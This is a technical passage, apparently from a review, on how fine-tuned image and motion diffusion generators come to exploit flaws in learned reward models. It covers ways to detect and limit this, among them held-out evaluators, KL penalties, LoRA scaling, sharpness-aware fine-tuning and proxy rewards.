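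A held-out evaluator also stops being held out once developers use it to choose checkpoints. Suppose 24 checkpoints are equally good and each held-out score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. The highest score would exceed the average by about 0.002 through luck. More test images would reduce that error, but they would not remove mistakes that the held-out evaluator shares with the training evaluator. Choosing the highest score favours checkpoints that exploit those mistakes. The same happens when developers tune learning rates or reward weights over many runs. Developers can address this by reserving one more evaluator and a new set of prompts for the final model, and using them only once.

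### Diversity and high-frequency noise

To measure diversity, the developer computes an embedding for each of a prompt's four images, averages 1 minus the cosine similarity over the six pairs, and divides the result by the same average for the original generator. The embedding should come from a network unrelated to the training evaluator. The developer has to calculate this separately for each prompt, because a generator can produce one fixed image per prompt and still look diverse across the test set. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which studies training with sampled rewards, shows outputs that were nearly identical across seeds and had distorted body proportions.

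Some loss of diversity is legitimate if the aim is a narrower style. A diversity measure can also become a training target. Clark and colleagues added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, measured by a perceptual distance called LPIPS. The images became more varied but also overly stylised, and their aesthetic scores fell.

A developer can use a spectral check to look for patterns too fine to notice easily. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies, and the developer measures how much of the image's variance comes from the highest ones, for example those above half the maximum frequency. Suppose an image's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a variance of 0.04, with 0.1% of it (0.00004) in that range. Adding static with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, raises the total variance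 by 0.0001, which is only 0.25%. About 80% of the added variance is in the high range, because static is spread evenly across frequencies and most of them are in that range, so the high-frequency variance triples.

Averaging the spectrum over all directions can hide regular patterns. *GRPO-Guard* found horizontal and vertical stripes in images from the DanceGRPO training method. Stripes appear as narrow peaks in the two-dimensional spectrum, so the developer should inspect it as well as the average. Spectral checks also produce false alarms, since a prompt about fur or gravel should produce fine texture, and they don't detect a golden tint, an extra limb or an over-smoothed face. A developer can also blur an image slightly and rescore it, or estimate how sharply the evaluator's score changes for slightly different images.

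### Fixed prompts and human raters

Looking at the images is the best way to find errors that nobody anticipated. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) distinguishes faults visible in a single image, such as garbled text the prompt did not request, from drift away from the original model. It checks for drift by comparing the new image with one that the frozen original model makes from the same prompt. The paper uses these comparisons as training rewards, but they are equally useful for monitoring.

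The fixed prompts should include cases in which the evaluator's usual preferences would be wrong. Clark and colleagues' generator made detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, so some prompts should request plain styles. Others should specify numbers of objects or ask for an empty background. Signs of trouble depend on the reward:

- *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports recurring colours and visual templates under human-preference rewards. Rewards that a program can verify led to missing or simplified backgrounds.
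- *HPSv3* reports that a generator trained on HPSv2 added meaningless accessories, spots of light and objects that the prompt did not mention.
- In *GRPO-Guard*, text covered more and more of the images from the middle of training onward.

Each of these can look like an improvement at first. A rater who sees one richly detailed picture may prefer it to a plain one, and won't notice that the generator now makes everything that way without seeing many of its pictures together. Raters should judge grids of images from several prompts and seeds as well as single pairs. They should see the prompt and the images in random order, without knowing which model made which image. Asking separate questions about realism, fit to the prompt and attractiveness helps to identify images that are attractive but wrong.

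Comparing a generator only with the model it started from can miss exploitation. The generator can improve greatly, then lose half of that improvement through exploitation, and still win the comparison. Comparing later checkpoints with earlier ones would detect the decline.

Small studies can also miss exploitation. With 100 prompts and one overall verdict on each, the margin of error on the preference rate is about 10 percentage points, twice that of the Pinterest study, which used 400 prompts. Adding raters makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't add prompts, and a small panel may have unusual tastes.

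### A claim that exploitation is absent

In *EasyTune*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) fine-tune generators of human movement with reward gradients, updating the weights at each denoising step. The frozen evaluator scores how well a movement matches its text description. They write that their method is "free from reward hacking" and cite a figure as quantitative confirmation, but that figure shows rendered movements. Another figure plots the training loss, which falls as the reward rises. This shows that the optimiser is working, but the curve would look the same during exploitation.

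Their user study is better evidence. They generated movements for the first 100 prompts of HumanML3D, a standard test set, and five people rated each movement. The raters preferred the fine-tuned models to both original generators tested, so the fine-tuned models in the study probably hadn't become worse overall. However, the study's description suggests that these models were trained with a KL penalty, which the main method omits, so the raters may not have judged the version that the claim is about.

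The automatic measurements are mixed. FID for one generator, MLD, improved from 0.473 to 0.132, which suggests that its movements became more like real ones. Its R-Precision, which tests whether a model can match each movement to its description, rose from 0.481 to 0.581. But recorded human movements score only 0.511, and another generator, MLD++, scored 0.548 before any reward fine-tuning. Once generated movements outscore recordings of people, a further rise is weak evidence that they have become better.

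Tan and colleagues also checked whether the evaluator could recognise realistic movement. Without a text description, it scored a recorded movement higher than a generated one in 48 of 50 cases. But the generated movements came from the original MLD, so the test doesn't show how the evaluator handles movements optimised to raise its score.

The same appendix later gives examples of reward hacking. When the prompt described a person who stands up, lifts their right foot and sets it down, an over-trained generator made the person lift the foot continuously. It could also make the person move forward while squatting when the prompt was to squat, then stand up and walk forward. Tan and colleagues recommend a KL penalty and early stopping, which would be unnecessary if the method itself prevented exploitation.

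Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that people preferred the tested models on average for those 100 prompts. Even if the raters had found no exploitation in the 100 cases, the true rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and longer training could increase it. Shen and colleagues, who developed SRPO, are more careful, saying only that they observed no reward hacking when they trained with CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1. But all three evaluators are CLIP models with closely related image networks, so this is little evidence of how SRPO would behave with a different kind of evaluator.

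## Keeping the generator close to its pretrained distribution

Many remedies for exploitation limit how far fine-tuning can move the generator from the model it started as. An evaluator is most reliable on images like those it learned from, and a pretrained generator mostly makes such images. The standard way to set a limit is to subtract a penalty from the average score:

E_p[r(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_pre), where KL(p ‖ p_pre) = E_p[log(p(x) / p_pre(x))]

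Here p is the fine-tuned generator's distribution and p_pre is the pretrained one. The KL divergence is zero when the two are equal, and it grows as p gives more probability to images that the pretrained generator rarely makes. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

### The distribution that the penalty aims for

Define a new distribution by reweighting the pretrained one:

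p*(x) = p_pre(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting log p_pre = log p* + log Z − r/β into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is highest when p = p*, so p* is the optimum. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses p* as the target for fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the theory more rigorously and extends it to other divergences. The derivation doesn't depend on how the optimiser estimates its gradient, so reward backpropagation and policy-gradient training have the same optimum.

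Suppose the pretrained generator produces images from some adversarial region once in a million samples, and the evaluator scores them 1 point higher than all other images. At the optimum, the region's share of samples depends on β:

| β | Extra weight, exp(1/β) | Share of samples in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.0724 | about 1 million | 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

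A region with prior probability m and score advantage Δ outweighs the rest of the distribution once the KL penalty's weight β falls below about Δ/ln(1/m), and the change happens within a narrow range of β. This threshold is proportional to Δ but depends on m only through its logarithm. With a 1-point advantage, a golden tint that 1% of pretrained images already have takes over when β falls to about 0.22. A pixel pattern with the same advantage but a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ doesn't take over until β falls to about 0.0004. A KL penalty should therefore be much better at excluding meaningless patterns than recognizable shortcuts such as the tint.

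If the score is the true objective plus an error, r = q + e, the error multiplies the density of each image by exp(e/β) before normalisation. If the error never exceeds 0.1β in size, it changes the final density by at most 22%. An error of 5β multiplies an image's density by 148 relative to an image that the evaluator scores correctly. The penalty therefore protects the generator only where the evaluator's error is small compared with β.

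The right β also depends on the evaluator's scale. Training on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV raised the score by only 0.0841. For a one-in-a-million region that scores higher by that amount, the threshold for β is 0.0061, so a β of 0.05 would allow very little change of any kind.

Uehara and colleagues distinguish a vanishing penalty from no penalty. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the highest-scoring image that the pretrained generator can produce. With β = 0, the optimiser may produce images that the pretrained generator cannot. This distinction gives less protection than it seems to, because a sampler that adds Gaussian noise gives almost any image some tiny probability, and a small enough β lets a high score outweigh that low probability.

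### Computing the penalty

Nobody can easily compute p(x) for a finished image, because many denoising chains could have led to it. Developers compare the chains instead. If both generators draw the next latent from a Gaussian with standard deviation τₜ, the KL divergence for that step is

‖μ_θ(xₜ) − μ_pre(xₜ)‖² / (2τₜ²)

and the average sum over the chain gives the divergence between the two chain distributions, assuming that they use the same starting noise. This sum can't be smaller than the divergence between the finished images, so it is a cautious measure of drift.

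The two means differ only because the two denoisers predict different noise. The penalty is therefore a weighted sum of squared differences between their predictions. The weights become simple for the noise schedule that Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, recommend. Rewriting their formula in this notation, the cost of a short step is approximately

½ Δₜ ‖ε_θ(xₜ) − ε_pre(xₜ)‖²

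where Δₜ is the step's increase in log(αₜ²/σₜ²), the log of the signal-to-noise ratio. Going from αₜ = 0.8 to αₜ₋₁ = 0.96 gives Δₜ = 1.89. If the predictions differ by just 0.01 in each of Stable Diffusion's 16,384 latent values, the squared difference is 1.64 and the step costs about 1.5. Small differences add up because there are so many values, which is one reason why a practical β is often tiny.

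Clark and colleagues used a version that takes less compute, adding the squared difference only at the last denoising step. Their DDIM sampler adds no noise, so τₜ is zero and the true KL divergence is infinite for any change. The squared difference is still a reasonable measure of drift, but the formula for p* no longer describes the result.

*ROCM* (Shekhar and Zhang, 2025) applies the penalty along the chain of a consistency model, a generator that predicts the finished image at every step and adds fresh noise between steps. The chain has eight steps, few enough to make backpropagation through all of them practical. (The printed objective adds the divergence to the reward, but a penalty should be subtracted.) The penalty sums the divergence over every step except the last, which is left out because it adds no noise. It therefore restricts changes to the final prediction only through the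 weights shared with earlier predictions, even though fine adversarial patterns probably survive best in the final steps.

Shekhar and Zhang also try replacing KL with other divergences. For two Gaussians whose means are d standard deviations apart, the KL divergence is d²/2, while the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − exp(−d²/8). As d goes from 1 to 10, the KL divergence rises from 0.5 to 50, while the squared Hellinger distance rises from 0.12 to almost exactly 1. Because the Hellinger penalty levels off at 1, it barely pulls back a generator that has already moved far away.

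### Why the starting noise matters

Fine-tuning normally changes the denoising steps but leaves the Gaussian distribution of the starting noise x_T unchanged. If the starting noise influences the finished image, the optimum of the penalised objective is no longer p*.

Suppose the generator starts from one of two equally likely noises, A and B. The pretrained generator turns A into a cat 90% of the time and B into a cat 10% of the time. Otherwise it makes a dog, so half of its images are cats. Let exp(r/β) be 9 for cats and 1 for dogs. Then p* contains 90% cats. But training can only reweight the outcomes separately for each starting noise. For A, the odds of a cat become 8.1 to 0.1, or 99% cats, and for B they become 0.9 to 0.9, or 50%, so only 74% of all images are cats.

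With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so there is nothing to reweight. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning with the exact KL penalty would therefore have no effect.

Uehara and colleagues' solution is to learn a new distribution for the starting noise. In the example, it would draw A 82% of the time and B 18%, which brings the share of cats back to 90%. Their method, ELEGANT, works in three stages:

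1. Generate images with the pretrained model, and train a network to predict the score from the starting noise.
2. Train a second diffusion process to produce starting noises that lead to high scores, with a penalty for departing from the usual Gaussian.
3. Fine-tune the main generator from these starting noises, using reward gradients and a penalty along the chain.

(The printed objective halves the penalty on the starting noise as well as the penalty on the chain, but the KL divergence contains the half only for the chain.)

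Domingo-Enrich and colleagues avoid the second generator by changing the sampler during fine-tuning. Their "memoryless" schedule adds so much noise early in the chain that the finished image is independent of x_T. A and B would then each lead to a cat half the time, and reweighting the outcomes of each 9 to 1 in favor of cats gives 90% cats. For an ordinary diffusion model, this schedule corresponds to DDPM, the original stochastic sampler. Users can return to a deterministic sampler after fine-tuning.

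### Reward gradients with a regularised target

Uehara and colleagues tested ELEGANT on a task with a known true objective, which is rare in this literature. A diffusion model generated DNA sequences of eight bases, and a frozen network predicted how strongly each would bind to a human protein. The researchers could look up the true binding activity, which they had withheld from the optimiser.

| Method | Follows the reward gradient | KL penalty | Predicted value | True value |
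|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through the whole chain | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Random truncation, as in AlignProp | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Fixed truncation, as in DRaFT-K | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Guidance | Yes | No | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO | No | Yes | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | Yes | Yes | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Without a penalty, fine-tuning through the whole chain produced the same sequence every time, and its true value was well below its predicted value. Changing where the backward pass stopped barely helped. Both penalised methods scored about 0.01 lower than the unpenalised ones on predicted value, but between 0.06 and 0.12 higher on true value.

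The last two rows are also close to the matched-score comparison that the image experiments lack. At almost the same predicted value, the gradient method, ELEGANT, had the higher true value. This is evidence that access to the gradient does not always make exploitation worse. But ELEGANT also learned its starting noise, and in a related run with equal rewards it drifted less than PPO (a KL divergence of 82, compared with 110). There are only 65,536 possible sequences of eight bases, so images may behave differently. In the image experiment with the aesthetic predictor, the team measured scores and drift and showed examples, but did not test whether people preferred the results.

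Adjoint Matching also uses reward gradients to aim at p*. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate an image with the current generator and the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute the reward gradient at the finished image.
3. Carry the gradient back along the chain using the pretrained denoiser's derivatives, which gives a vector gₜ at every step.
4. Train the new denoiser to predict the pretrained denoiser's output plus a correction proportional to gₜ.

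For a denoiser that predicts noise, the formulas of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reduce to the target

ε_pre(xₜ) − σₜ gₜ/β

This has the same form as the modified noise prediction in classifier guidance. Fine-tuning in effect builds guidance into the denoiser's weights, using a gradient computed on the finished image instead of a noisy one. The program treats the target as a constant, so the last step is ordinary regression at each noise level.

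Unlike the gradient that DRaFT computes, the carried-back vector leaves out the terms for how the fine-tuned part of the denoiser would respond to a change in its input. Those terms average to zero at the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) calls the result a simplified surrogate that keeps the same optimum and avoids computationally demanding derivatives. The paper also writes the objective for general noise schedules, although the memoryless schedule is the one that cancels the bias from the starting noise.

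Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report that Adjoint Matching improved realism, kept good diversity and generalised better to preference models not used in training. But reaching p* accurately doesn't by itself prevent exploitation. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.05, an exact optimiser puts 99.8% of its samples in the adversarial region.

### Scaling the LoRA weights and stopping early

A developer can also limit drift without a penalty. Clark and colleagues trained generators on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and compared three remedies, using PickScore as the held-out evaluator:

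- They multiplied the LoRA weights by a constant below 1 after training.
- They used earlier checkpoints from the same run.
- They added the last-step penalty, training a separate generator for each strength.

Scaling the LoRA weights gave the best results. With a scale s, each layer computes h = W₀x + sBAx, so s = 0 restores the pretrained generator and s = 1 keeps all of the fine-tuning. A large model trained on three evaluators at once used s = 0.75.

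A rough calculation suggests why this can work well. For small changes, the shift in the denoiser's predictions and the gain in score are both proportional to s, while the KL penalty depends on the square of the shift. A scale of 0.75 would therefore keep 75% of the gain with 56% of the KL penalty, and a scale of 0.5 would keep half the gain with a quarter of the penalty. The approximation becomes unreliable when the generator has changed a lot, and it doesn't explain why scaling did better than stopping early. A longer run may average out more of the noise in the gradient, giving the final change a better direction than an early one.

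The comparison is weak evidence against KL penalties in general, because it tested a penalty at only one of the 50 steps. PickScore may also have missed errors that it shares with HPSv2. The practical advantage is clearer, because a developer can try many scales and checkpoints from a single training run, whereas each new penalty strength needs a new training run.

Clark and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse to near-identical images directly. They randomly disabled parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but diversity collapsed even when they disabled 95%. They also rewarded differences between images in a batch. This led to overly stylised images when they measured the differences with LPIPS, and the results with Euclidean distance were also unsatisfactory. To save computation, they compared each image only with the one in the same position in the reversed batch, so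 a batch of four required two comparisons instead of six.

A diversity reward favors any variation, including variation that no user wants, whereas the KL penalty is more selective. The penalty equals E_p[log p(x)] − E_p[log p_pre(x)], so reducing it spreads samples out while keeping them likely under the pretrained generator.

### Whether the penalty only delays exploitation

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, which uses PPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, presents the most direct challenge to KL penalties. It reports that runs with and without a penalty showed similar hacking at comparable rewards, and concludes that the penalty mainly changes how quickly hacking develops.

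This is surprising in theory, because p* has the lowest KL divergence of all distributions with the same average score. If drift causes exploitation, the penalised generator should look better at an equal score, as it did in the DNA experiment. The results may differ because the pretrained generator already makes some images with the favoured styles and missing backgrounds that the paper describes, so making more of them increases the penalty only slightly. The finding also rests on visual judgement, without published measurements, and it may not hold for exploits that use fine patterns the pretrained generator almost never produces.

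The paper's own remedy is to add a second reward. GenEval checks whether the requested objects are present, and training with it alone often removed the background. Adding a human-preference score kept the objects and gave richer scenes. This reduced and delayed the hacking, but shortcuts could still dominate after enough training, so the paper also recommends stopping early.

Some of that improvement may also come from slower progress on GenEval. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a GenEval score of 0.499 when trained on three rewards together, compared with 0.639 when trained on GenEval alone for the same number of iterations. A fair test of the second reward would compare images at equal GenEval scores, as the paper did for the KL penalty.

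Shekhar and Zhang are more positive about regularisation. They found that maximising the reward alone often led to overfitting and reward hacking, while penalising divergence from the pretrained model stabilised training and gave more robust results across several metrics. The two findings are compatible. After the same amount of training, a penalised run can be better than an unpenalised one because it has moved less from the pretrained model, but it may be no better once both reach the same score. The penalty still helps developers who train for a fixed time.

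A uniform penalty also limits changes that users would welcome. *GARDO* therefore penalizes only samples whose rewards are uncertain. It also updates the reference model periodically, so that the penalty doesn't hold the generator close to an outdated reference.

Updating the reference weakens a uniform penalty. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the density by exp(r/β), so n stages give the same result as training once with β/n. With β = 0.2, the one-in-a-million region has a 0.015% share after one stage and about 77% after three. The selective part of the penalty can prevent this only if that region is identified as uncertain.

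### Correcting the generator during sampling

A developer who has chosen too small a β can partly undo the mistake without retraining. Combining the pretrained and fine-tuned distributions as a geometric mixture gives

p_pre(x)^(1−λ) p*(x)^λ ∝ p_pre(x) exp(λr(x)/β)

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/λ. In the example, training at β = 0.05 puts 99.8% of samples in the adversarial region. Mixing with λ = 0.5 gives the optimum for β = 0.1, and the region's share falls to 2.2%.

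At a single denoising step, both generators draw from Gaussians with the same variance, and the geometric mixture is another Gaussian whose mean is the weighted average of theirs. The sampler can therefore use

ε_λ = (1 − λ) ε_pre(xₜ) + λ ε_θ(xₜ)

*DeRaDiff* (2026) uses this kind of mixture at every step to imitate generators trained with other penalty strengths. It needs predictions from two denoisers, whereas scaling LoRA weights needs only one.

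Mixing the noise predictions at each step doesn't give exactly the right distribution of finished images, because adding noise to a geometric mixture of two distributions doesn't produce the geometric mixture of their noisy versions. A guidance scale above 1 is inexact for the same reason. The formula also assumes that fine-tuning reached p*. A generator trained without a penalty has no β to adjust, and if it has collapsed to one image, its density is close to zero everywhere else. Averaging the noise predictions may still restore some variety, but how much can only be found by testing.

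The weight can also change along the chain. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) starts with the pretrained model and gradually shifts to the fine-tuned one. Early steps mostly determine the layout, so this keeps much of the pretrained generator's variety in composition, while the later steps add the style the evaluator rewards. It is less suited to preventing grain or oversaturation, because the fine-tuned generator controls the steps that produce them.

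### Choosing β, the LoRA scale and the stopping point

Shekhar and Zhang found a good balance when the divergence term was about a tenth of the reward, which can be used to choose a first value of β. If HPSv2 scores are near 0.3 and the KL divergence is about 10, this gives β = 0.003. Adding a constant to every score changes the β this rule suggests, even though it doesn't change the optimum for a given β. A β of 0.003 is also about half the threshold of 0.0061 calculated earlier for a one-in-a-million region, so the generator could still come to exploit the evaluator in a long enough run.

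A developer can also use the threshold formula to choose β. The developer first trains briefly without a penalty, finds an exploit, and measures how much it raises the score, then checks how often the pretrained generator makes such images. If none of 10,000 samples shows the exploit, its true rate is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, and with a score advantage of 0.0841, β must be at least 0.024 to keep the exploit below about 1% of samples. This β also limits real improvement, because an image that deserves a score 0.02 higher than another becomes only 2.3 times as likely relative to it as before. The calculation covers only the exploit that the developer found.

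The LoRA scale and the stopping point take less compute to choose, because one training run provides all the candidates. Taking five checkpoints at scales of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives 20 generators. Each generator produces the 200 fixed test images described earlier, for a total of 4,000, compared with about 160,000 for one of Clark and colleagues' large training runs. Held-out evaluators can narrow the 20 to three or four, and human raters can compare those with the original generator.

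*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* suggests that exploitation depends mainly on the score reached. If so, stopping at a set score will carry over better to a run with a different learning rate or β than stopping after a set number of updates. The same score won't carry over to a different evaluator, and a different pretrained generator would need new human ratings.

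## Making the evaluator's gradient harder to exploit

A KL penalty or a smaller LoRA scale limits how far the generator moves but does not correct the evaluator's errors. Developers can also change the gradient the generator receives so that it leads less directly to those errors. Adversarial training did this for the classifiers used in guidance. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* describes adversarial training as impractical for preference models, because they would need more capacity and more labelled data. It proposes RSA-FT, a method that does not change the evaluator's weights.

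### Flattening the score

RSA-FT replaces an image's score with the lowest score in its neighbourhood:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ < ρ

Suppose one image scores 0.30 and its neighbours all score at least 0.29, while another scores 0.34 but has a neighbour that scores 0.25. Ordinary training favours the second image, but the flattened score favours the first.

An exact search for the lowest neighbour would be slow, so RSA-FT takes a single step of length ρ against the reward gradient, δ = −ρ∇ₓr/‖∇ₓr‖. The average drop in score over this step is the paper's sharpness indicator:

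S₁ = E[r(x) − r(x + δ)]

For small ρ, the drop is about ρ‖∇ₓr(x)‖, so maximising the flattened score roughly means maximising r(x) − ρ‖∇ₓr(x)‖, which penalises steepness.

RSA-FT also perturbs the generator's weights, an idea it takes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also perform well. One update works as follows:

1. Generate an image x₀ with the current weights θ, and compute the reward gradient with respect to both the image and the weights.
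2. Compute δ as above, and a weight change ε = −ρ_w∇_θr/‖∇_θr‖.
3. Generate the image again with weights θ + ε, add δ to it, and score the result.
4. Differentiate this score with respect to the weights, treating δ and ε as constants, and apply the update to the original θ.

The joint objective is to maximise E[r(x₀(θ + ε) + δ)]. The second generation and backward pass roughly double the computation per update.

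Flattening has no effect on the gradient of a linear score. If r(x) = wᵀx, the lowest score in the neighbourhood of x is wᵀx − ρ‖w‖. The subtracted term is the same for every image, so the gradient is still w. Flattening can discourage exploits only where the slope changes between neighbouring images. It can't correct a score that rises steadily with golden light, or the many small weights whose combined effect Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

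To test whether sharpness goes with exploitation, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and tracked S₁ alongside scores from two held-out evaluators. S₁ had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. But these measurements come from a training run, where anything that rises steadily will correlate negatively with anything that falls. They also report that the one-step version of S₁ correlated better than versions with more steps, so the published figures may be the most favourable.

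The largest improvement was for AlignProp, which backpropagates through a random number of steps. These are the results on the HPD prompts, the test prompts released with HPSv2:

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, image perturbation only | 30.98 | 21.22 | 0.453 |
| AlignProp, weight perturbation only | 31.56 | 21.43 | 0.511 |
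| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Plain AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 and lowered PickScore, which looks like mild exploitation. RSA-FT raised all three scores. (The paper's ablation table gives slightly different HPSv2.1 and PickScore values for plain AlignProp, 25.12 and 20.35.)

But the training score also rose by seven points. If flattening worked mainly by keeping the optimiser away from undeserved high scores, the training score should have risen less than before. The plain AlignProp run probably optimised poorly, so much of the improvement may come from better optimisation. That run had gained only 1.4 points over the original generator, while ReFL gained 11.4 in the same experiments and AlignProp reached 34.0 in the earlier DRTune comparison. For ReFL, which had already trained well, RSA-FT raised HPSv2.1 from 34.95 to 35.81 and PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13.

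The image perturbation is also puzzlingly small. The researchers chose a length ρ of 0.01, which changes each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image by about 0.00001 if spread evenly. The corresponding figure in the adversarial training of classifiers was 0.002. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3, changing ρ from 0.001 to 0.1 changed the HPSv2.1 score by at most 0.3 points, so the result hardly depends on how large a neighbourhood is flattened.

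Nearly all of this evidence comes from other reward models. The human study, with 17 annotators, is too small for definitive conclusions, according to the paper. RSA-FT did not consistently keep the generator closer to the original. It lowered the FID between the original and fine-tuned generators' images from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL, but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune.

### Why dropout did not prevent collapse

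Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units on every pass, is a simpler way to make an evaluator less predictable, but DRaFT's generator collapsed even with 95% dropout in the aesthetic predictor. Such heavy noise had so little effect because the predictor is linear. At a rate of 0.95, dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.05 and multiplies the kept units by 20, so every unit's average contribution stays the same. For a linear predictor wᵀf, where f is the CLIP embedding, the average score over all dropout patterns is therefore wᵀf, and the average gradient with respect to f is w. Dropout adds noise to the training signal without changing the objective. The gradient from a single pass has a cosine similarity of only about 0.22 with w, but averaging 400 passes raises it to 0.98. Even DRaFT's small runs scored 8,000 images, enough for most of the noise to average out.

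Taking the minimum over dropout patterns would have changed the objective. A unit that contributes 1 point to the ordinary score contributes 20 in one pass out of 20 and nothing in the others. Its average contribution is still 1, but its minimum is 0, so a high score that relied on a few units would disappear.

The contrast between averages and worst cases is only part of the explanation, because it also matters where the noise enters. Dropout in the predictor leaves the image and CLIP unchanged, so a pattern that exploits CLIP gets the same embedding on every pass, whereas RSA-FT shifts the image itself. Averaging over random noise in the image would also flatten narrow peaks, as in the earlier example with sine waves, and the RSA-FT paper mentions Gaussian averaging as an alternative for future work.

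The two experiments also measured different outcomes, since dropout failed to preserve diversity, whereas RSA-FT improved held-out scores. Even with a perfect evaluator, an objective that contains only the average score is highest when the generator always produces the best-scoring image for each prompt. Flattening may change which image scores best, but it doesn't reward producing more than one image.

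### Following a proxy's gradient

Another approach is to train a second network to imitate the evaluator's judgements, then use the second network's gradient. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* while distilling Stable Diffusion 2.1 into a consistency model that makes images in two to four steps. Their training loss combines the usual distillation loss with a reward for the model's one-step output. Following ImageReward's gradient directly filled the images with high-frequency noise.

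The proxy reads latents instead of pixels. It combines CLIP's text encoder with a new latent encoder, pretrained the same way as CLIP's image encoder. Each training iteration uses three latents for the same prompt: one from a real image, one from the generator, and one from a slowly updated copy of the generator. ImageReward scores the decoded images, and the proxy scores the latents. For each of the three pairs, a softmax turns each scorer's two scores into a probability of preferring the first member. Training updates the proxy to reduce the KL divergence between the two scorers' probabilities, and updates the generator using the proxy's gradient.

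The method uses only ImageReward's preferences among these three images, not its derivative, so it also works with evaluators that have no derivative. A pattern that exploits only the proxy raises the proxy's score at first, but ImageReward then scores the resulting image, and the next updates to the proxy correct the mistake. These updates don't correct ImageReward's own mistakes, which the proxy learns to reproduce.

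The table gives results for images made in four steps. The HPSv2.1 column averages the benchmark's four categories, and FID compares the images with real photographs from the MS-COCO data set.

| Evaluator used in training | Gradient from | HPSv2.1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 19.1 |
| ImageReward | The evaluator | 31.7 | 42.7 |
| ImageReward | The proxy | 26.9 | 17.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | The evaluator | 34.0 | 25.1 |
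| HPSv2.1 | The proxy | 28.2 | 17.5 |
| PickScore | The evaluator | 29.1 | 22.0 |
| PickScore | The proxy | 24.0 | 16.3 |

With the proxy, both measures were better than for the model trained without a reward, and the high-frequency noise disappeared. But the proxy-trained models also gained less score, so some of the benefit may come from having optimised less. A fair test would stop the direct run with ImageReward at an HPSv2.1 score near 27. The paper's human ratings don't help settle this because they cover only models trained without the proxy.

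HPSv2.1 gave high scores to the noisy images from ImageReward training. Li and colleagues suspect this is because HPSv2.1 shrinks images to 224 × 224 pixels before scoring them, which hides fine noise. A held-out evaluator that shrinks its input is a poor check for grain. Shrinking doesn't explain why the noise arose. ImageReward, PickScore and CLIPScore all use the same input size, but only ImageReward led to noise, even when the team gave the reward an extremely large weight. Over-optimising HPSv2.1 produced repeated objects and saturated colours, PickScore muted the colours, and CLIPScore led the model to write words from the prompt into the picture.

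### Latent Reward Registers

*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes the gradient from inside the generator. Its generators, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, use a transformer as the denoiser. The team adds 32 learned vectors, called registers, which read the frozen transformer's internal activations without altering them. A small network uses the registers to predict how an evaluator would rank the finished image, even while the latent is still mostly noise. The team trained the registers on HPSv3 and ImageReward rankings of four images for each of about 30,000 prompts.

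At a noise level of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the registers on Stable Diffusion 3 agreed with human choices 68.3% of the time across four data sets. The best earlier model of this kind reached 66.5%, and HPSv3 reached 74.8% on the finished images.

Training a copy of the generator, the student, repeats four operations along its own denoising chain:

1. At the student's current latent z, compute the step Δ that the frozen pretrained generator would take.
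2. Compute the gradient of the registers' score with respect to z, and rescale it to ĝ, whose entries have a root-mean-square size of 1.
3. Set the target for the next latent to z + Δ + α·RMS(Δ)·ĝ, where RMS(Δ) is the root-mean-square size of the entries of Δ.
4. Train the student's step to match the target by minimising the squared error, treating z and the target as constants.

If Δ has a root-mean-square size of 0.1 and α = 0.4, the reward always adds a correction of size 0.04, however steeply the score changes. But normalising doesn't change the gradient's direction, and it amplifies weak gradients as well as shrinking strong ones, so the registers' correction is just as large where their score is almost flat.

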